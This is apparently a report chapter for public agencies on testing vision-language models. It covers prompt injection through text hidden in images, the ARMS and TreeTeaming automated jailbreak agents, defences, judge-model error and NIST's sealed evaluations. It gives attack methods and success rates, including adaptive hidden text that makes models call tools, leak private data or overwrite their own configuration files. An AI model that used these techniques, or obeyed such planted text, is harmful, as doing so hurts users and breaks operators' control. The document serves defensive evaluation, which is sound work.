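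Noise tests miss these hidden instructions because noise contains no words. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) added a short false diagnosis to photographs of skin lesions and compared its effect on image encoders' output with that of blur and heavy file compression. Both moved the output of BiomedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, by similar distances, 0.36 for the text and 0.30 for the corruption. But the text moved it towards the meaning of the false diagnosis, with alignment 0.37 higher than for unrelated phrases. The same measure was 0.02 for corruption, no different from chance, and 0.04 for a meaningless overlay of the same size and contrast as the text.

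A test that records only how far the output moves, or how much accuracy falls under noise, would therefore make the text and the blur look like roughly equal threats. Raising the noise level would not help. The faint letters in the cancer study differed from their background by 17 brightness levels out of 255, about twice the limit of 8 that many pixel tests use. Random noise of that strength could in theory contain such a sentence, but this is so unlikely that no tester would ever see it.

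### Results on newer models

The two original experiments tested models from 2024. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on more recent models, although it used scanned documents instead of images of tumours or streets. Each of its 100 test cases paired a document with an ordinary question about it. The attacker added text to the image to try to make the model instead run a software tool with exact settings or disclose personal data from its confidential instructions.

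The older method of writing a plain instruction into the picture has largely stopped working in this setting. It triggered the tool in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and never extracted personal data from any of them. The rates from the cancer study and CHAI should therefore not be used as estimates for current models.

Chen and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which showed that the weakness remains. One model rewrote the text after seeing how the target responded, for up to 1,600 attempts per case. The attack triggered the tool in 47% of cases on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Personal data leaked in at least 90% of cases on all three. Text tuned only on Claude Opus 4.7 still triggered the tool 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini, so an attacker does not always need to test the text on the system an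 agency uses.

A tool call is also a hard target, because one wrong character makes it fail. Getting a model to overlook a tumour requires only a wrong answer to a simple question, so it may still be easier than it appears from these figures. This test included neither the tumour images nor the CHAI signs, so the current rates for those tasks are unknown.

Hidden text has become less effective against some models. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast until the text almost matched the page, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0% on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Councils that use any version of Gemini to read documents have good reason to test for text this faint.

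### Defences and their costs

Clusmann and colleagues tested three defenses: a reminder to follow high ethical standards, a second copy of the model acting as a supervisor, and the two combined. None of these helped Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the reminder cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Supervision worked much better in the fruit-sorting tests, where a second call to the same model reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 27.0% to 4.1%. This is probably because the command already named the right basket or the sorting rule, so the supervisor could check the robot's plan against it. A request to describe a scan doesn't include the diagnosis, so the supervisor has to find it in the same doctored image.

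Paul and colleagues found a similar problem when two different components check each other. Their skin-lesion system pairs a VLM with a tool that looks up similar past cases. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "not cancer", two components that are both wrong must agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. When the tool cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching, both were wrong in 55% of all cases, and disagreement revealed only 29% of the cases where at least one was wrong. Searching with the whole photograph raised the share revealed to 57%, because shrinking the larger picture made the false text too small for the tool to read.

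Chen and colleagues compared several simple defences on the newer models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the hidden text still triggered the tool.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Tell the model to treat image text as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Blur by shrinking and re-enlarging the image | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Extract the text separately and mark it untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

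The best choice depends on the model, so an agency would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model version. The figures also overstate the protection, because the researchers tuned each attack against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the blur could try larger letters.

Removing all text is the most thorough defence. In the fruit-sorting tests, software that painted over all writing stopped every attack. But the model then can't read a scanned tree order, a medicine label or the marker that shows which side of an X-ray is the left. Li and colleagues' filter finds each piece of text, has a language model rate how much it looks like a hostile instruction, and blurs only the risky pieces. On Gemini 3 Flash, it cut the success rate of attempts to send a user the wrong way from 54% to 8%. Li and colleagues describe the harm to normal use as limited but give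 no figures.

Evaluators should measure how often a defence makes a model ignore helpful signs, because obeying signs is often part of the job. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, built a test set of helpful and misleading signs. One helpful sign says that a microwave is out of order, which should stop a household robot from using it even if its owner has asked for hot food. Six existing defences made models ignore too many of the helpful signs. The researchers' own defence uses separate models for perception and decision-making, and they report that it keeps over 95% of helpful signs while cutting the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Those are the best results of any defence here that leaves text visible, though the same team designed both the defence and the test.

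Agencies should also check which attack a defence was built for. *AVERT* (2026), for instance, protects against instructions encoded in calculated pixel changes. Even if it succeeds, a model could still be vulnerable to instructions printed on a sign.

### Building a suite for written instructions

A useful test suite starts with matched images: the same scan or street with no added text, with harmless text, and with the attack. The clean version shows how often the model fails without an attack. The version with harmless text shows whether a failure came from the attack's message or from the presence of any text. The attacker's preferred answer should also be correct for some images, such as scans of healthy organs and photos of safe roofs, so that a model can't pass by always giving the cautious answer.

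As with the Retention Score, testers should count refusals separately. Clusmann and colleagues treated them as harmless, but a refusal would leave a scan unread at a hospital that relied on the model. Testers should also record wrong answers that the attacker didn't ask for. Samarakoon and colleagues scored task correctness separately from attack success because a robot can ignore the attacker's note and still put the banana in the wrong basket.

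Typed and visual attacks need testing together as well as separately. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent that can change files on its owner's computer, receiving messages from a public chat channel. Hostile text alone never made GPT-5.5 overwrite its own configuration files, but text combined with a doctored image did so in 90% of cases. An agency's public chatbot that accepts both text and images could therefore pass separate tests of each and still be vulnerable to a combined attack.

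For systems that use cameras in the field, the test suite needs printed signs and real photographs taken at the distances, angles and light levels the system will meet. Testers should report the height of the letters in pixels when the image reaches the model. Paul and colleagues found that the effect on image encoders rises sharply between 6 and 10 pixels, and that shrinking a large photograph to the encoder's input size can take clearly legible text below that range. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the text was too small, and the same attack could work if the supplier later raises the resolution. An agency that works from paper can run the equivalent test by printing the doctored document and scanning it on the office machine.

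The evidence is thinnest on the last check, which is whether the human operator notices the instructions. Clusmann and colleagues call their faint text non-obvious to human observers, but they describe no test with radiologists or anyone else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that surgeons watching the screen are not a sufficient safeguard, because the captions look like routine equipment readouts. That is plausible, but they didn't test it on surgeons. Li and colleagues printed some of their notes in a language the wearer might not know, or in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and the glasses still picked them up.

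An agency that already plants known errors in its officers' queue could settle the question by adding attacked images, with clean and harmless versions for comparison. It should record separately whether people see the text and whether they overrule the model, because someone can miss the text and still spot a wrong diagnosis. The model's explanation may help reviewers. In the fruit-sorting tests, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, and in the CHAI trials GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a crash before citing the sign as a reason to drive on. But the explanation helps only if it appears on the operator's screen and the operator has time to read it, which is unlikely when a drone is making an emergency landing.

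## ARMS and the automated search for harmful answers

The tests on scans and street signs each pursued one goal set in advance. A public chatbot faces thousands of possible harmful requests and many ways to disguise each one, too many for people to try by hand. ARMS is a software agent that automates this search. Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that hid text in scanned documents, presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. They work at the University of Chicago, the University of Illinois, Meta and Virtue AI, which sells AI red-teaming and helped fund the research. Virtue AI benefits commercially if automated attacks look powerful, so the way the team counted its successes deserves scrutiny.

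### How the loop works

ARMS can start from a ready-made list of harmful requests or from a written policy. With a policy, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads the definition of one risk category, such as document forgery, and writes requests that would break the policy. A filter then removes requests that are too alike.
2. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, looks in its memory for attacks that worked on similar requests.
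3. It picks one of 17 attack strategies and produces a picture with accompanying text. Some strategies move the request into a picture of an office document or a diagram, some spread it over several turns, and some distort the image.
4. The agent either applies another strategy to the result or sends it to the target model.
5. A judge model, also GPT-4o by default, scores the reply for harm.
6. If the score is too low, the agent revises the attack using the judge's feedback. It stops when an attack succeeds or after 30 turns.
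7. The agent stores the attack if it worked well.

The memory is a grid with one slot for each pair of risk category and strategy. A new attack enters a slot only if the slot is empty or the new attack did more harm than the old one, so a single successful trick can't fill the whole memory. The agent also ignores its memory some of the time to look for new approaches. For the $i$-th request, the chance of this is

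$$\epsilon_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-(i-1)}$$

The first request therefore doesn't use memory, but by the fifth the chance of ignoring memory is only 12%, so nearly all the free exploration happens at the start of a run.

### What ARMS found

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for ARMS and X-Teaming, an earlier agent that attacks with text only. The general set has 60 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The financial set has 80, which Chen and colleagues generated from a report by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers.

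| Target model | X-Teaming, general | ARMS, general | X-Teaming, financial | ARMS, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 65.2 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 93.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 | 93.3 | 33.8 | 91.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.1 | 95.2 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 79.8 | 11.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 93.1 | 71.3 | 93.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.7 | 98.5 | 75.0 | 100.0 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are poor estimates for anything an agency would buy now. Chen and colleagues also generated requests from the EU AI Act and from a list of web security risks. For the two Claude 4 models, the other methods' results on these two sets seem to be swapped. The EU set has 65 requests and the security set has 50, so rates on the security set should be multiples of 2%, but the published multiples of 2% are in the EU column. The swap doesn't affect the figures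 for ARMS itself, but it makes some of the reported margins wrong.

Using only its text strategies, the agent still scored 88.5% on Claude 3.7 and 85.4% on GPT-4o on general requests, about seven points below the full version. An agency that switched off image uploads would have removed only a small part of this risk.

Much of the remaining success comes from repeated attempts. The best single strategy scored 49.4% on Claude 3.7, and trying every strategy once and keeping the best result scored 84.0%. ARMS reached 95.2% by combining and revising strategies over more attempts. Against GPT-4o, ARMS led X-Teaming by 65.6% to 47.3% after two queries, but by only 81.5% to 80.4% after five. A small office that ran a fixed list of known attacks would have found most of these failures without an agent.

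Chen and colleagues also removed or changed parts of ARMS to see which ones mattered, again attacking Claude 3.7 on general requests. Success fell from 95.2% to 89.4% without memory, to 85.6% when the agent retrieved seven past attacks instead of three, and to 82.9% when it had to act without reasoning first. Each of the 60 requests accounts for 1.7 points, so the drop without memory amounts to three or four requests and could be luck, while the larger drop without reasoning is more convincing.

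Attack success also depends on which model runs the agent. Against GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 93.1% to 99.4% when Claude 3.7 ran the agent instead of GPT-4o. A test that finds no harmful answers therefore goes out of date as attackers get better models, even if the agency's system doesn't change.

To measure diversity, the researchers turned each attack into a CLIP vector and took one minus the cosine similarity between pairs. ARMS averaged 0.423, against 0.294 for the best of three other methods and 0.216 for X-Teaming. The comparison with X-Teaming is weak because X-Teaming's vectors represent only text, while those for ARMS combine text and image. The measure also scores attacks as more diverse when they look different, though the same request placed in a picture of an email and in a picture of a chat window may exploit the same fault. An agency would learn more from counting how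 many separate repairs the successful attacks require.

Because ARMS adapts its attacks to each target, its results can't be used to compare models on equal terms. Chen and colleagues therefore also published a fixed set of 1,020 attacks, 20 for each of 51 risk categories. Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 35% to 54% of these, depending on the group of categories, while the live agent's success rate against the same model was 74% to 96%. A fixed set can be used to rank models, but it understates what a persistent attacker could do. The ranking may also be unfair to Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, because successful attacks on those two models make up about 90% of the larger collection from which the set was drawn.

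The collection's attacks can also serve as training data. Training InternVL3-38B on 2,000 of them, paired with reasoned refusals, along with 4,000 ordinary examples, cut ARMS's success rate from 87.7% to 29.2% on the EU requests, but only from 98.5% to 69.6% on general requests. A supplier's model therefore still needs to be tested with a new search for attacks, even after training on a published attack set.

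### What three related systems add

ARMS chooses from a list of strategies that people wrote. Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, describe a system that invents its own, starting from a single example. It arranges them in a tree, with broad ideas as branches and specific strategies as leaves. A language model refines the most successful strategy if its success rate is above a threshold

$$\tau = \max\left\{0.4\left(1 - \frac{N}{15}\right),\; 0.1\right\}$$

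where $N$ is the number of strategies so far. Otherwise, it adds a new strategy, up to a limit of 15. The system is choosy early on and later settles for refining weaker ideas. A second component carries out each strategy using 11 image tools.

TreeTeaming averaged an 89.5% success rate across 12 models, ranging from 61.6% on Claude 3.5 to 100% on LLaVA-1.5. When the researchers replaced the tree with a plain list, the success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 87.6% to 71.8%, probably because the list produced many small variations on the same idea.

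The most useful finding for suite design is that attack strategies transfer between models better than finished attacks do. Finished attacks developed against Qwen2.5-VL worked only 29.4% of the time on GPT-4o. When TreeTeaming kept the strategies and built new attacks from them, the rate was 82.8%. An agency whose supplier changes the model should therefore store its testers' methods as well as their images. Old test items can also make a model look safer than it is. Adding a conspicuous but harmless object to the pictures in one older attack raised its success rate on GPT-4o from 3.4% to 87.5%.

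*TRUST-VLM*, presented by Chen, Li and colleagues at ICML in 2025, took a narrower approach. The system gives a model examples of attacks in its prompt, then uses the target's replies to improve both the image and the text. Li and colleagues criticise it for working within a strategy that people have to choose beforehand, which is a fair objection if the aim is to discover unknown attacks. But a council that already knows its main threat is a doctored planning drawing may get more from refining that attack than from finding 14 others.

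REVEAL, Jindal and Deshpande's system for building conversations around web images, takes only a written harm policy as input, and an agency can substitute its own. It also compares direct requests with conversations that lead up to the same subject. Across five models, harmful answers rose from 5.8% for direct requests to 11.4% for conversations, and refusals fell from 19.5% to 5.8%. The change was largest for Phi-3.5-Vision, which refused 57% of direct requests but only 6% of conversations. Pixtral's rate of harmful answers was nearly the same for direct requests (10.1%) and conversations (10.6%).

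A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single question does, because one harmful answer in any turn counts as a failure. If each of six turns were as risky as a direct request, about 30% of conversations would fail. The real figure is lower because the early turns are deliberately mild. The doubling is good evidence that testing with single questions misses failures, but it doesn't show whether long conversations weaken a model's safeguards or only give it more chances to fail.

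### How a success rate can mislead

In the ARMS results, "attack success rate" refers to two different measures. For the policy sets, it is the share of requests whose answers received the top harm score of five. For the general set, it is the average of scores between 0 and 1, so a partly harmful answer counts as a partial success. The cut-off also matters a great deal. In a separate analysis of Claude 3.7's answers on the EU set, 76.9% scored five, but 93.9% scored at least four.

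Repeated tries can inflate the rate further. For five older attacks used for comparison, Li and colleagues ran each test case five times and counted the case as a success if at least one output was harmful. If each output had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the reported rate would be about 41%.

TreeTeaming can refine each case up to five times, which differs from repeating the same test because each attempt uses the results of the last. A reader also can't reliably infer a 10% single-run failure rate from a 41% rate over five runs. If a model always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, five runs still give 10%. An agency should ask for both the first-try rate and the rate after several tries, because an ordinary member of the public may ask once while an attacker will keep trying.

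Judge models make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If $p$ is the true share of harmful answers, the share it flags is $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and so

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If the judge flags 20% of answers, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the true rate of harmful answers is $0.15/0.85$, or about 17.6%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would correctly flag about 159, wrongly flag about 41 and miss about 18 harmful ones.

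The correction is small here but would be large if harm were rare. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the same judge would flag 5.9% of all answers, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of its flags would be false.

An agency needs both error rates to use this formula, and a single accuracy figure doesn't provide them. Li and colleagues report that their judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91% of 200 answers. The other 9% could be mostly misses or mostly false alarms, which would have opposite effects on the result.

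TreeTeaming uses a second model to reject test cases that don't follow the intended strategy. Li and colleagues report that 91.9% of the cases it approved were sound and that it kept 98.3% of the sound ones. But those figures don't show how many of the unsound cases it missed. A human annotator found 27 unsound cases in the sample of 200, and the model had approved 15 of them.

Adaptive search makes judge errors worse because the judge's scores help determine when the search stops. Each harmless answer the agent submits is another chance for a false flag, which ends the search and counts as a success. Chen and colleagues argue that bias is minimal because the judge sees only the answers, not the attacks. They also had people score 50 answers from each of two sets, and GPT-4o's scores matched theirs exactly for 86% of the answers in one set and 82% in the other.

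Chen and colleagues' checks with a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave mixed results. The two judges gave the top score to similar shares of Claude 3.7's answers to the EU requests, 76.9% and 78.5%. On the general requests, however, GPT-4o scored 96.7% of answers at 0.75 or higher, while o3-mini did so for 83.3%. With o3-mini as the judge for attacks on GPT-4o, success on the EU set rose from 76.9% to 100%. The researchers think a reasoning model guides the search better, but a more lenient judge would produce the same increase. An agency can guard against this by having people, or a judge that played no part in the search, grade the final answers.

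Combining harm and refusals into one number can also mislead. Jindal and Deshpande's Safety-Usability Index is the harmonic mean of the two rates, $2dr/(d+r)$, where $d$ is the rate of harmful answers and $r$ is the rate of refusals. Lower scores are better. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model that never refuses gets a perfect score of zero however many harmful answers it gives. On direct requests, Pixtral had the highest rate of harmful answers, 10.1%, but also the best index, 1.7%. GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than half as often, but its index was worse, at 4.3%.

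### Who decides what counts as harm

All these rates depend on what the testers chose to call harmful. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, CHI 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming data. The study excluded multimodal models, but ARMS and TreeTeaming draw their requests from the same kind of public benchmark.

Ten of the 22 reused existing data and generally adopted its definitions of harm. One focused on illegal activity because it seemed "most important and most straightforward". Another found that a popular dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly rephrased the same few. Nineteen worked only with single questions. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red-teaming language models, although one pointed out that judging instructions for making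 poison gas takes a chemist's knowledge.

The interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a successful attack. One said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a question about bombs with instructions that wouldn't work. Some judge models would count that as a success. Others struggled with answers that began with a refusal and then complied.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook where a system will operate, who will use it and how conversations develop. Their sample leans towards academia, with 15 doctoral students and only three people from industry, so teams that test commercial products may do better. But much of the public test data comes from academia, and an agency that downloads a benchmark also gets these oversights. One interviewee, by contrast, asked what the application was for, such as an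 insurance company or a customer service agent, before choosing any data.

### What generic categories leave out for an agency

A benefits office might use a VLM to read payslips and answer claimants' questions. If a claimant uploads a payslip for £1,200 every two weeks and the model reads it as monthly pay, it would put their yearly income at £14,400 instead of £31,200. It might then tell them that they qualify for a payment they will later have to return. A judge looking for violence, fraud or hate would find nothing wrong with that polite reply, and could easily miss one that includes a stranger's address from another case file.

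Generic test suites can also penalise an agency's system for doing its job. Legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation are three of the ten harm categories in TreeTeaming's main test. A benefits chatbot has to explain legal rules about money and illness, but a model that refused every request in those categories would score well even though it couldn't answer those questions.

The labels can mislead buyers too. ARMS's requests based on the EU AI Act test whether a model will help someone do what the Act forbids, such as manipulating people without their knowledge. They don't test whether an agency's own use of the model is lawful, so a supplier shouldn't present a low score on them as proof of compliance.

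An agency could keep the search loop and replace the harms. The table sketches how this might look for the benefits office.

| Failure | Test material | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of eligibility | Invented claims whose correct outcome caseworkers have agreed | Compare the answer with the agreed outcome |
| Leaked case file | Invented files, each with its own code and personal details | Search replies for the code and details, then check by hand for paraphrases |
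| Wrong appeal deadline | Photographs of decision letters | Compare the date with the letter |
| Refusal of a proper request | Medical letters and photographs of injuries | Count refusals |

Most of these failures have a known right answer, so the agency would need a judge model far less often and would avoid many of the judge's errors. Eligibility errors need two counts, one for people wrongly told they qualify and one for people wrongly told they don't, because the consequences differ. The files have to be invented, since sending real ones to an attacking model at an outside company would itself be a leak. The test also has to run on the whole system, because a model not connected to the case database can't reveal anything from it.

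ARMS's memory grid would be a useful record of coverage, with the agency's failures along one side and the attack strategies along the other. ARMS keeps only the most harmful attack in each slot, so the agency would also need to log unsuccessful attempts. Otherwise, an empty slot could mean either that the system resisted an attack or that no one tried it.

Caseworkers, appeal lawyers and claimants' advisers are better placed than computer scientists to write the list of failures. They could start with complaints and decisions that tribunals have overturned. The CHI interviews suggest combining this list with evidence from actual use. One interviewee set out 22 risk categories in advance, which keeps testing systematic but can miss unexpected problems. Another read real conversations first and then grouped them into six types of risk. This method catches those problems, though it depends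 more on the reader's judgement. An agency could set its categories first, then revise them using a few months of logs and perhaps cases from public volunteers.

The supplier also has to allow the tests. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory because its red-teaming research involved generating harmful content, which broke the terms of use. An agency that plans to run a search like ARMS should first get written permission in its contract. Otherwise, the supplier may cut off the agency's live service as well as the test.

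## NIST's sealed tests of vision-language models

Suppliers can block an agency's tests, and a small agency may be unable to pay for them. A government laboratory can avoid both problems if suppliers bring their models to it. On 27 July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to NIST (2026), the first three tasks use large VLMs to analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST seals the test data, keeping them from developers so that nobody can train a model on them.

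NIST's work of this kind started with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation* (NIST now often writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI). NIST's *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) set out a similar arrangement for software that spots 37 kinds of activity in video. NIST would run the software on its own hardware, using sealed data, then post the scores on a public leaderboard.

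### Who takes part

Participants in AITE can supply data or models. A data provider, which could be an agency, submits a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how well leading models perform. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Both roles are open to anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules, according to the programme's *Overview & Road Map* (NIST, 2026). NIST tests models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows.

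A model has to work with NIST's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of software commands for exchanging data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a question-and-answer page, says NIST protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but not secret material. However, the road map lists security strong enough for agencies' operational data in this category as a goal for the finished programme, so an agency should check before it sends real case files. NIST's *AITE Overview* commits NIST to posting every submitted system's results with the submitter's name and to producing a summary report at least once a year.

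NIST scheduled the first evaluations for August 2026 but has not dated the programme's four phases. In the first phase, it accepts a very limited number of outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It then plans to add more kinds of task, and later to increase the numbers greatly, eventually aiming for hundreds of tests. For now, an agency that reads tree orders or assesses storm damage won't find a test that resembles its work.

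### What sealing prevents

Contamination occurs when test items leak into a model's training data. Developers collect pictures and text from the web in bulk, so they can take in a public test set, answers included, without meaning to. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. If a model would get a share $a$ of fresh items right and has memorised a share $c$ of the test, its expected score is

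$$a + c(1-a)$$

A model that gets 60% of new items right and has memorised a quarter of the test would score 70%. It would rank above a better model that scores 65% without having memorised any of the test.

Developers can't train on test items they have never received, so NIST must keep the items from them during the test as well as before it. If NIST sent the pictures to a model on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could store them. NIST describes AITE's environment as sequestered, its word for sealed, but doesn't specify in its road map or FAQ whose machines would run a closed commercial model.

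Repeated entries can also weaken a sealed test, since a supplier could submit ten versions of a model and advertise the one that scored best by luck. NIST has promised to post results for all submitted systems, so buyers should at least be able to see the results for the other nine.

### The public safety task

Many public safety agencies have more cameras than people to watch them. Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* (2021) describes an earlier NIST project whose staff wanted software that could alert someone when a camera showed a fight starting. Privacy concerns made it hard for them to get test footage. The new test uses scripted videos, which probably avoids this problem.

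The test specification *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (NIST, 2026) describes 9,000 still images from these videos, which were mostly filmed from a distance. The images are grouped into 3,000 sets of three, in chronological order. If a set contains evidence of an event, its frames show the event's start, middle and end. The model receives each set with a fixed prompt asking whether the frames contain evidence of a public safety event, and must answer yes or no. Human annotators who watched the videos supplied the correct answers. The specification doesn't list the events that count, so a buyer can't tell whether the test includes fires, fights or someone collapsing in the street.

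The test is easier than real monitoring in one respect. Whoever selected the frames knew when each event began and ended, but a live system would have to find the right moments in hours of footage.

A miss is an event that the model fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of an event that didn't happen. NIST combines the two rates into a cost:

$$C = 1 \times 0.01 \times P_{\text{miss}} + 20 \times 0.99 \times P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

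The formula assumes that 1% of scenes contain an event and that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a miss. A model that never raises an alarm misses every event and costs 0.01. NIST divides by that amount to get the final score:

$$C_{\text{norm}} = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980 \times P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Lower is better, and never raising an alarm now scores 1.

With a multiplier of 1,980, a model that dispatchers might well find useful can score worse than one that never reports anything. Suppose a model catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet scenes. In 10,000 scenes, 100 of them with events, it would report 90 events and raise 99 false alarms. It would score 19.9, which is worse than the score of 1 for a model that never reports anything. NIST's introduction to the task mentions loss of lives, so the costs of a miss and a false alarm may be the wrong way round.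 If a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, the same model would score 0.15.

The text and the parameter table agree, though, and there is a case for being strict about false alarms. If software checked 100 cameras once a minute with a false alarm rate of 1%, dispatchers would get about 1,440 false alerts a day and would soon stop checking the alerts.

But 3,000 sets are too few for such a strict score. Even if nearly all of them were free of events, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66, and two would give the model a worse score than one that never reports anything. A model that raised no false alarms in 3,000 quiet scenes could still have a true rate of up to about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, and that rate alone would add nearly 2 to its score.

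NIST's margins of error would not reveal this problem. NIST calculates them by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the score for each. If the results contain no false alarms, none of the samples will either, so the published margin would reflect only variation in the misses.

### The first results

The quantum task uses pictures of how a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor structure that traps single electrons, responds to changing voltages. *Quantum Dot Control* (NIST, 2026) has the model estimate the probabilities that a picture shows no dot, one dot or two. The score is the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones.

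The genomics task in *Human Genome Variant Curation* (NIST, 2026) pairs a picture of DNA sequencing data with a list of variants that the picture supposedly contains. The model classifies the whole list as correct or incorrect, and its score is the average of its miss and false alarm rates.

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one model, which NIST calls only Example Model 1. It is open-source and dates from autumn 2025. The table gives its scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, beside the score of a strategy that ignores the images.

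| Task | Trials | Example Model 1 | Strategy that ignores the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 at most, by answering one third for each state |
| Genomics | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.5, by always giving the same answer |
| Public safety | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 0.01 before NIST's division or 1 after it, by never raising an alarm |

The model did worse than the blind strategy on the first two tasks. The quantum score may partly reflect overconfidence, because a model that always put 100% on one state and was right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27. The genomics score is harder to explain, because NIST's choice of difficult regions of the genome could bring a model down to chance but shouldn't push it below.

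NIST doesn't state whether the public safety figure is the cost before or after the division, and the two readings give very different results. If it is the cost before division, the model did nearly seven times worse than one that never raises an alarm, and gave false alarms on about 0.3% of quiet scenes. If it is the cost after division, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of events. A dispatch centre would need to know which reading is right before using the result.

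A single year-old model is a poor guide to what agencies can buy now. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says its results are not endorsements.

### What sealing costs

Outsiders can't inspect the sealed items to find out why the genomics result was below chance. The cause could be the model, confusing wording in the prompts or wrong labels. If the test set were public, anyone could look at the pictures and check, but with AITE, buyers have to rely on NIST's own checks. Four experts independently inspected all the labelled quantum diagrams, while the genomics data had a spot check on top of earlier validation of the method. For the public safety videos, NIST gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

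Sealing also doesn't hide the data from the organisation that provided them. A company that supplied a dataset and entered its own model would already know the answers, so buyers should check who provided the data used for a score.

Sealed sets also become outdated. All three date from April 2026, and cameras and sequencing machines will change. NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve, but one model's score on a new set won't be directly comparable with another's on the old one.

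Finally, participation is voluntary, so a supplier whose model does badly in private trials can choose not to enter. As a result, the leaderboard will probably make the market look better than it is. A model's absence is weak evidence that it performs badly, particularly while NIST accepts so few entries. Once NIST can test every bidder, agencies could give suppliers a reason to take part by asking for an AITE result before they buy.

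### Competence without attacks

The specifications for the three tasks include no hostile inputs, such as pixel changes calculated to mislead the model, planted instructions or jailbreaks. Some genomics prompts contain false information because the task is to find wrong variants, but they aren't designed to redirect the model.

AITE measures competence on unseen images. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, needs this evidence because a model that can't recognise a fire in a clean picture is no use to a dispatcher, even without an attack. But competence on clean images doesn't show that a model can resist attack. In the CHAI experiments, GPT-4o did better than InternVL on clean scenes, but hostile signs fooled GPT-4o more often.

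Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* called AITE "focused on AI model safety analysis" and linked it to the agreements under which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates companies' models. But NIST's announcement is about measuring performance on data that models have not seen, and the word "safety" appears in it only in "public safety", the name of one task's field. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* also described AITE as a test of performance on unseen data.

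PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* linked the launch to calls for independent testing before deployment. AITE can meet only part of that demand because it tests models, not systems.

NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, written for a separate programme on the risks and impacts of AI, distinguishes model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities, from red-teaming, which tries to induce risks, and field testing, which examines effects in regular use. AITE is model testing by those definitions. NIST (2025) reported that the ARIA pilot used all three methods. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December.

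An agency could add attacks to AITE by acting as a data provider and submitting matched images with and without hostile text. The road map doesn't rule this out. Suppliers couldn't train on the sealed attacks, but the attacks wouldn't adapt to each model as those from ARMS do.

### NIST's draft guidance for evaluators

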